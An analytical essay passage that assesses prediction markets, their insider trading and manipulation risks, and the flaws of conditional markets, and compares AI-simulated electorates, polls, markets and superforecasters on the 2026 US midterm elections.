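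A single upset does not show that a price below 100% was wrong, but it is some evidence. The Irish Times' *Lula’s shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026) makes the first point about Brazil. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that candidates priced at 95% win 95% of the time and that they win only 80% of the time. A loss is four times as probable in the second case, so after seeing one, the observer should put the chance of the second case at 80%. This works only if the observer chose the race before knowing the result, and journalists chose these three elections because the favorites lost. If the exchanges offered 50 independent elections in a year, each with a favorite correctly priced at 90%, there would be five upsets on average and an 89% chance of at least three.

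The better criticism of the Brazilian price is that the polls available to traders did not support it by themselves. A poll published the day before the runoff had Bolsonaro ahead by 50.5% to 49.5%, and another a few days earlier had a tie, according to 张's *1300亿美元财富一日蒸发* ("$130 billion in wealth evaporates in a day"), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg column by Jonathan Levin. The poll with Bolsonaro ahead had a margin of error of 2 points for each candidate's share, so sampling alone gives the lead a standard error of about 2 points. A 1-point lead then implies about a 69% chance of winning, and less after allowing for other polling errors. To justify 80%, traders had to believe that the polls understated Bolsonaro's support, as many Brazilian observers did.

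Few of the people setting that price were Brazilian voters, because the finance ministry had blocked both exchanges in April. Bolsonaro's price rose from about 64% to 80% between the two rounds on less than $32 million of Polymarket trades, out of $249 million traded on the election overall. These facts weaken the argument that the price reflected local knowledge, but they do not prove that the price was wrong.

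The upsets also contrast with Le's finding that political favorites won more often than their prices implied. Le's data end in 2025, but three elections picked because they were surprising can't show that the pattern has changed since then. The American midterms in November were a fairer test because forecasters could list the races in advance.

### Insider trading and manipulation

People with inside information trade in these markets. American prosecutors have accused a soldier of using classified information to bet on the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and an engineer at Google's parent company of betting with internal search data. Schwarz reports that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) measured how far each of 41.6 million Kalshi trades moved the price. Trades moved it further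 in "single-name" markets than in broad ones, which suggests that some traders there knew more than others. The firms that supply most of the offers still made money, because other customers bet too often on "yes" in markets that usually ended in "no".

Insiders cheat the people they trade with but make prices more accurate. They also make it harder to compare simulations with markets, since a simulation that uses only public news may be less accurate than a price that reflects inside information.

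Manipulators have the opposite effect, at least at first. Someone who pushes a price above the true probability offers a profit to anyone who sells. The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that markets can therefore stay reliable despite manipulation. Whether they do depends on how much money is ready to trade. In the Kalshi inflation market of May 2025, a purchase of $33.60 would have used up the cheapest "yes" offers and raised the price to 33 cents, but raising it further would have taken another $3,336. People can also fake activity by trading with themselves or with partners. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that 17.7% of Polymarket accounts traded mostly with a few others, which may be a sign of faked activity, but these accounts made only 3.9% of purchases by value.

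### Conditional markets

A government usually wants to know what a policy would do, and an ordinary market on unemployment can't show that. Economists have proposed using pairs of conditional markets instead. One contract might pay $1 for each percentage point of next year's unemployment rate if Congress passes a jobs bill, and refund everyone if the bill fails. The other would pay the same amount per point if the bill fails, and refund everyone if it passes. The difference between the two prices isn't necessarily the bill's effect.

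That reading can be badly wrong even if every trader is well informed. Suppose the bill would lower unemployment by one point whatever the state of the economy, and Congress is more likely to pass it when it expects a recession.

| | Recession coming | No recession coming |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that the bill passes | 80% | 20% |
| Unemployment if it passes | 7% | 3% |
| Unemployment if it fails | 8% | 4% |

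The bill passes with a recession coming 32% of the time (0.4 × 0.8) and without one 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2). So if it passes, the chance of a recession is 32/44, or 73%. If it fails, the chance is 8/56, or 14%. The correct prices are therefore

$$0.73 \times 7 + 0.27 \times 3 \approx 5.9 \quad \text{if it passes}$$

$$0.14 \times 8 + 0.86 \times 4 \approx 4.6 \quad \text{if it fails}$$

The markets predict that unemployment will be 1.3 points higher if the bill passes than if it fails, although the bill itself lowers unemployment by a point. Both forecasts are right, so no trader can profit by correcting the difference between them. The bill is more likely to pass when the economy is weak, and the prices reflect that.

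Asking traders just before the vote would help if they knew everything that Congress knew about the economy by then. The prices with and without the bill would then differ by one point in the right direction, whether or not a recession was coming. A more reliable solution is to let a lottery decide whether the policy takes effect. The average forecast would then be 4.6% with the bill and 5.6% without it. But few legislatures would agree to a lottery. If they used one only one time in twenty and canceled the trades otherwise, traders would tie up their money without any return 95% of the time.

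A simulation can avoid this problem by running the same households with and without the bill, as SocioVerse2 does with media campaigns. Researchers can check at most one of the two results against real events, and the price in the matching conditional market could serve as a rival forecast for that result.

### What the markets are useful for

Schwarz asks whether this trading produces information that anyone needs. Sports account for about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for over 80% on Polymarket. After removing subjects that seemed useless to an outsider, Schwarz sorted 6,797 markets by what a reader might learn from them.

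| Use | Markets | Money traded | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Wars and other geopolitical risks |
| Predicting policies | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | A government shutdown, a Federal Reserve nomination, a TikTok ban |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | American interest rates (85%) |
| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | The Epstein files (about two-thirds) |
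| Producing new information | Dozens, on AI | $25 million | Which company has the best model |

Schwarz finds the markets most useful for watching risks, since news organizations report the prices, and shipping companies and energy traders can act on them. They are much less useful for discovering risks, because a story has to be well known before it attracts enough traders. In December 2021, a Kalshi market gave a 3% chance that Germany's COVID-19 cases would exceed a certain level a week later, just before the Omicron variant pushed cases past that level. Kalshi's markets on the pandemic attracted only $8,000 on average.

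Schwarz thinks economic prediction markets mostly repeat forecasts already available from futures and professional forecasters, but provide them faster. This fits the results of Diercks and colleagues. Markets on tariffs seem more valuable, because businesses had few other forecasts of which rates would take effect. Conditional questions have had little success so far. Metaculus has tried them but found few people who use the answers.

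Schwarz's categories depend on personal judgment, and Schwarz's company could gain if people turned from markets to AI forecasts. The analysis also measures demand mainly by news coverage, which would miss investors who watch prices privately. Some investors do seem to watch them. According to Levin's column, investors treated Bolsonaro's odds as a guide to the value of Brazilian assets, and about $130 billion in stock-market gains disappeared after Lula won.

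## Election forecasts by simulation, polls, markets and experts

Aaru simulated voters before it simulated wealthy investors. According to *No people, no problem* (Albergotti, 2024), the company built each district's electorate from census data and gave every agent hundreds of personality traits. The agents searched the internet for the kind of news that the people they represented would see. After a gunman shot Donald Trump in 2024, many agents switched to Trump, and many of them switched back within hours as they read more about the shooter. A simulated poll usually used about 5,000 agents, took at most 90 seconds, and cost less than a tenth as much as a survey of people.

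Aaru's showpiece was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June 2024, where George Latimer beat Jamaal Bowman by 58.7% to 41.3%. Albergotti reports that Aaru's forecast came within 371 votes of the result, which is less than half a percentage point in a race with 80,000 voters. If each of 5,000 agents gives one answer, chance typically moves a candidate's share by 0.7 points, so even an unbiased simulation would need some luck to come that close. This is also only one race, and the company had good reason to mention it afterwards because the forecast was accurate.

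In September 2024, Aaru forecast that Kamala Harris would win the national popular vote by 4.2 points. Trump won it by about 1.5 points, so the forecast had the wrong winner and missed the margin by almost 6 points. But it was not a final forecast, and it came about seven weeks before the election. At the end of that month, Cerina and Duch (2024) reported in *The 2024 U.S. Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* that their AI poll gave much the same vote shares as ordinary polls. This made it a cheap substitute for an ordinary poll, but it could be no more accurate than the polls it resembled.

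The American midterm elections of November 3, 2026, allow a much fuller comparison, because researchers used simulations to forecast races that pollsters, traders, superforecasters and poll-based models also forecast. The Democrats gained nine Senate seats, giving them a 56–44 majority, according to *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026). They also took the House easily. Most forecasters had expected them to do well but underestimated how well.

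### Verasight's simulated Senate electorates

The main test of simulated voters is Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, by G. Elliott Morris, Benjamin Leff and Peter Enns. They started with a table of 21 million combinations of voters' traits. They adjusted it to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.

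The researchers finalized the simulated margins five weeks before the election, so the language models could not have used the results. They compared these margins with polling averages from the same day.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
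| Error after removing the average lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |

The last row follows from the first two. The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance around that average, so the part that remains without the lean is

$$\sqrt{8.3^2 - 5.7^2} \approx 6.0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{6.4^2 - 3.8^2} \approx 5.1$$

About two-thirds of the gap in squared error between the simulation and the polls came from the simulation's larger lean. If a forecaster had known both leans in advance and corrected for them, the two methods would have been fairly close in accuracy.

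Verasight scored the simulation and the polls on the returns available on November 5. Ballots counted later change the true margin, which shifts both methods' errors by the same amount in each race. The two methods would have tied only if those ballots had moved all 14 races by more than 7 points toward the Republicans, so the final results can't plausibly have changed which method was more accurate.

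The simulation got the direction of most demographic divides right. Its estimates for groups of voters had a correlation of 0.79 with those from CNN's Voter Poll, but it understated the differences between groups, whereas Pew's digital twins exaggerated them. Verasight's largest errors concerned young voters, independents who lean toward neither party, and people who did not vote in 2024. Party labels and past votes are of little use for predicting how such people will vote with a language model, and their votes may change the most from one election to the next.

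The researchers also simulated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey whose results were not yet published. Comparing the simulated answers with those results will provide a second test on data the model could not have seen.

### What 14 races can establish

The difference between 6.0 and 5.1 points could easily be due to chance. On a standard test for comparing two spreads on the same races, it would be statistically significant only if the simulation's errors and the polls' errors had a correlation of about 0.97 or more. The polls' one extra correct winner is even weaker evidence.

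The lean is harder to judge because all 14 races took place on the same day and could have moved together. For example, the Democrats won all six Senate races that the Cook Political Report rated as toss-ups. One party or the other would win all six in only 1 of 32 elections if the races were independent coin tosses, but in 2 of 7 if half the variance in each race's error came from a shared national cause.

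In Verasight's test, the common lean accounted for 47% of the simulation's squared error and 35% of the polls'. If 47% is roughly the correlation between the simulation's errors in different states, the formula for correlated agents implies that 14 races provide about as much information about the simulation's usual lean as two independent races would.

It would therefore be risky to correct the next simulation by adding 5.7 points to the Democrats' margin. The silicon samples of Argyle and colleagues understated Trump's vote share in 2016 and overstated it in 2020. Verasight's result is still strong evidence against a large advantage for simulation, because a simulation much more accurate than a free polling average would have been unlikely to do worse on this many races, even in one unusual year.

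The polls' own Republican lean may come from how some pollsters weight their samples. These pollsters ask people how they voted in 2024 and weight the sample so that the answers match the actual result. Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting, in *Total Recall Bias*, argued before the election that some disappointed Trump voters no longer admitted voting for him. Weighting would then give too much influence to those who still did, making the poll too Republican. They estimated the effect at about 2 points in a typical national poll, or about 1 point using only Verasight's data.

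Verasight drew its personas from a table matched to the actual 2024 results, so faulty memories can't explain the simulation's lean in the same way. But if the model predicted that most people would vote as they had in 2024, this matching would also have pulled the forecast back toward that year's result.

### A simulation that leaned toward the Democrats

A second simulation, of the House elections, erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their personas invented biographies and memories of important events, and showed current news to a random subset. Each persona then decided in stages whether to vote and for whom, a process modeled on research into how people answer survey questions. From one week of answers, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the answers of every type of voter in every district, and weighted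 each type by its share of the population.

In the simulation, Democrats won the national House vote by 18.7 points, while the polling average at the time had them ahead by 8.7. Personas with only demographic traits had produced a result less Democratic than the polls, and adding biographies, memories and news moved the estimate well past them. Personas that saw news favored the Democrats more than those that did not, but the difference was very uncertain.

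Verasight reports that polling averages missed the House popular vote by more than 4 points. If the averages still showed a Democratic lead of about 8.7 points at the end, and underestimated Democrats as they did in the Senate races, the Democrats won by about 13 points. The simulated margin would then have been almost 6 points too high, a larger error than that of the polls but much smaller than the 10-point gap between the simulation and the polls had suggested.

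The two simulations differed in their personas, their use of news and the races they covered, so it's unclear which difference reversed the partisan lean. A forecaster can't assume that simulated voters are always too Republican or always too Democratic. In Jonaitis and colleagues' own comparison, describing the same electorate in more detail was enough to change the margin noticeably.

Neither result shows whether using personas worked better than asking a language model directly. Wheeler (2026) tested direct forecasts informally in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, telling ten chatbots in October to read the polls, the betting markets and Wheeler's own model, then predict who would win each chamber. All ten correctly chose the Democrats for both. Without that material, six of them expected the Republicans to keep the Senate.

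The chatbots gave no probabilities, so nobody can score their forecasts properly, and their agreement is weak evidence because they had read the same sources. Still, the exercise suggests that much of their accuracy came from the polls and prices rather than from a general understanding of voters. Simulated voters may depend on them just as heavily.

### Polls, models and markets during the campaign

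Political scientists published some of the earlier forecasts in a special issue of the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics*. Its 17 studies, including *Polling Without People*, used methods ranging from economic models to betting markets. *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026) reports that all 12 House forecasts in the issue favored the Democrats, but most contributors expected a narrow Republican majority in the Senate. The experts were right about the House, but most were wrong about the Senate, where the result was not narrow.

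The broadest comparison of models and markets is a *New York Times* analysis of forecasts for individual races. Its main finding was that prediction markets were no more accurate than forecasts based on polls and other indicators for most of the campaign, but did better near the end, when the polls and forecasts were out of date (quoted in Political Wire, *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?*, 2026).

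This pattern makes sense if traders spend most of a campaign reading the same polls as everyone else. Yglesias (2026) observed in September in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* that the markets broadly agreed with the polls and did not seem to add much to them. In the last days, however, traders can react to news before any poll has had time to measure it.

Morris, who co-wrote Verasight's report, also runs FiftyPlusOne, a site that publishes polling averages and a poll-based model. In *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, Morris (2026) writes that the *Times* analysis ranked the site's model first over the whole campaign, but acknowledges that the markets were more accurate on individual races in the final days.

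FiftyPlusOne had scored itself a day earlier. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final probabilities that several forecasters gave the Democrats.

| Forecaster | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin (Nate Silver's site) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
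| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| *The Economist* | 92–93% | About 50% |

For the Senate, Silver Bulletin had a Brier score of 0.032, FiftyPlusOne 0.043, Polymarket 0.056 and Kalshi 0.060. Morris treats such scores as a test of calibration, but each one covers a single event, so whoever gave the Democrats the highest probability was certain to score best once they won. The House result was only 1.04 times as likely under FiftyPlusOne's 98% as under Kalshi's 94%, so it hardly favors one forecaster over the other. The Senate result is somewhat better evidence against *The Economist*'s even odds, since it was about 1.6 times as likely under FiftyPlusOne's forecast.

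Morris also reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecast of who would control the Senate beat both markets on all 95 days from August 1 to the election. All 95 comparisons depend on the same outcome, so they show only that the model gave the Democrats a higher chance than the markets did each day. Its forecasts for individual Senate races scored better than Kalshi's on 94 of those days and better than Polymarket's on 92. In the House races, the markets scored slightly better for much of the summer. The comparisons of individual races cover many more outcomes, but a model that gave the Democrats slightly higher chances than the markets did would have scored better in most close races that year.

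The final polls varied widely in accuracy. Stevenson compared the last surveys by five organizations with the results of the six toss-up Senate races. The *New York Times* and Siena missed the margin by an average of 2.1 points, AtlasIntel by 2.4, YouGov by 4.0 in the five races it polled, and Emerson by 7.2 in the four it polled. Every error of more than 5 points understated the Democrats. AtlasIntel, however, overstated them in four of the six races, and its average error was only about 0.3 points when overstatements and understatements were allowed to offset each other.

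### Forecasts from the day before

Good Judgment compared its superforecasters' November 2 predictions for 16 Senate races with Polymarket's prices that day. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Good Judgment published the scores while Alaska was still counting votes and assumed that Mary Peltola, the Democrat, would win. Alaska certified her win on November 23 (Gooding, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*, 2026), so the scores did not need to be revised.

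Good Judgment also gave the scores for a Sullivan victory, 0.108 and 0.130, which make it possible to calculate each side's forecast for Alaska. Changing the winner of one race out of 16 changes the average score by $(2p-1)/16$, where $p$ is the probability given to Peltola. The superforecasters therefore gave Peltola about 68% and Polymarket about 73%, so the market was closer in that race.

The superforecasters gained most of their lead in a few other states.

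| State (all won by Democrats) | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Superforecasters' gain in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.06 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.05 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.04 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.02 |

Iowa accounts for about two-fifths of the superforecasters' lead. If the Republican had won there, it would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. If the Republican had also won South Carolina, as both the superforecasters and Polymarket traders expected, Polymarket would have been very slightly ahead. In all five states, the superforecasters gained by being more confident in the Democrat, so a national shift toward the Republicans could have turned several of these gains into losses at once.

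The market could catch up quickly, as it did in Kansas. On October 26, the superforecasters gave the Democrat, Adam Hamilton, a 52% chance of winning, and Polymarket gave him 38%. A week later they were only 2 points apart. The superforecasters' lead in that state would have been much larger if the comparison had used the earlier date.

*Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) compares Polymarket's prices on the day before the election with Nate Silver's House model across 415 districts. Polymarket did better, with a Brier score of 0.0249 against 0.0285 for Silver's model. The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, and two equally good forecasters would differ by at least that much about 13% of the time. McClure calculated the standard error as if districts were independent. The three largest differences were all in North Carolina, which suggests that the districts were not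 independent and that the true uncertainty is probably larger.

McClure published these scores on November 13, when some districts still had no final result. To erase Polymarket's lead, Silver's model would have had to beat it by an average of 0.09 per district in the 16 remaining districts with Polymarket prices. A forecaster who gives 55% to an event that happens beats a rival who gives it 45% by slightly more than that. Silver's model is unlikely to have averaged an advantage that large over 16 districts, so the final count is unlikely to have reversed the order.

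Polymarket's lead is consistent with the *Times* analysis, which also found markets ahead near the end. McClure notes that Silver instead compared how Senate forecasts changed over time, and found that models predicted the Democratic wave before markets did.

### Why the scores do not make one ranking

The table brings the main results together. The figure for *Polling Without People* is the estimate based on the polling averages' error.

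| Forecast | Date of forecast | Races | Measure | Result | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated electorates | About September 29 | 14 Senate races | Root-mean-square error in margin | 8.3 points | Verasight |
| Polling averages | About September 29 | 14 Senate races | Root-mean-square error in margin | 6.4 points | Verasight |
| *Polling Without People* | One week, before mid-October | National House vote | Error in margin | Almost 6 points | Estimated from Verasight's figure |
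| Final *Times*/Siena polls | October 23–November 1 | 6 Senate toss-ups | Average absolute error in margin | 2.1 points | Stevenson |
| Markets and poll-based models | Whole campaign | Individual races | Brier score | Markets ahead only near the end | *New York Times* |
| FiftyPlusOne | Eve of the election | Control of the Senate | Brier score | 0.043 | Morris |
| Kalshi | Eve of the election | Control of the Senate | Brier score | 0.060 | Morris |
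| Superforecasters | November 2 | 16 Senate races | Brier score | 0.086 | Good Judgment |
| Polymarket | November 2 | 16 Senate races | Brier score | 0.101 | Good Judgment |
| Polymarket | November 2 | 415 House races | Brier score | 0.025 | McClure |
| Silver's House model | November 2 | 415 House races | Brier score | 0.029 | McClure |

Only forecasts with the same date, races and measure can be compared directly. Polymarket appears twice with prices from the same day, and its House score is a quarter of its Senate score. Most House districts are safe for one party and so easy to forecast, so the lower score doesn't mean its traders were four times as good at forecasting the House. In 289 of the 415 districts, Polymarket and Silver's model had almost identical scores.

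Safe seats also explain some impressive claims about accuracy. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98% accurate (*Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises*, 2026). If 400 of the 435 House seats are safe, someone who calls those correctly and tosses a coin for the other 35 will get about 96% of the seats right, on average.

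An error in the margin can't be placed on the same scale as a Brier score, because a poll with a large error can still show the winner ahead. The Democrat James Talarico led the final *Times*/Siena poll in Texas by 7.1 points, and Josh Turek led the one in Iowa by 1 point. Both won, though the polls missed the margins by 5 and 3.5 points respectively.

Suppose a forecaster turns these leads into probabilities by assuming a typical error of 5 points.

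| Poll | Error in margin | Implied chance of winning | Squared error of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5.0 points | 92% | 0.006 |
| Iowa | 3.5 points | 58% | 0.177 |

The Texas poll was less accurate about the margin, but its Brier score as a forecast of the winner was about a thirtieth of the Iowa poll's. Assuming a different polling error would change both scores, even with the same poll results.

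Counting correct winners treats a 1-point lead and a 12-point lead as the same forecast. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) used such a count and found that markets mostly did better than late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. Treating each of Verasight's 14 simulated leads as a certain win would have produced five wrong calls and a Brier score of 5/14, or 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Polling averages, treated the same way, would have scored 4/14, or 0.29.

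For a fair comparison between the simulated electorates and a market, Verasight would have had to commit to probabilities as well as margins, and use that day's Polymarket prices for the same 14 races. The *Times* analysis suggests that the market would have had little or no advantage over polls that early, so it would have been easier for the simulation to beat in September than in November.

### Who had an interest in the results

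Verasight has a business reason to prefer surveys of real people, and it built the simulation that lost to the polling averages. In the study's favor, the researchers documented their method, used a recent model and finalized the forecasts in advance, and the polling averages also did badly. But the result applies only to their design, and a company that specializes in simulation might have built a better one.

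Morris's FiftyPlusOne sells polling averages and forecasts to financial firms and political campaigns, so he benefits when simulations do badly and when poll-based models beat markets. Good Judgment chose the 16 races in its comparison and scored its own forecasts. It sent those forecasts to paying subscribers before the election, so it could not easily have changed them afterwards, but this does not show how it chose the races.

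Companies that run prediction markets also promote them. *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit* (Boniello, 2026) describes a public argument after the election in which Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, promoted the markets' record and Silver, who publishes a rival model, objected. The *Times* has less at stake in a contest between models and markets, although it runs its own polls. McClure had expected Silver's model to win and published the data for each district, so anyone can repeat the calculation.
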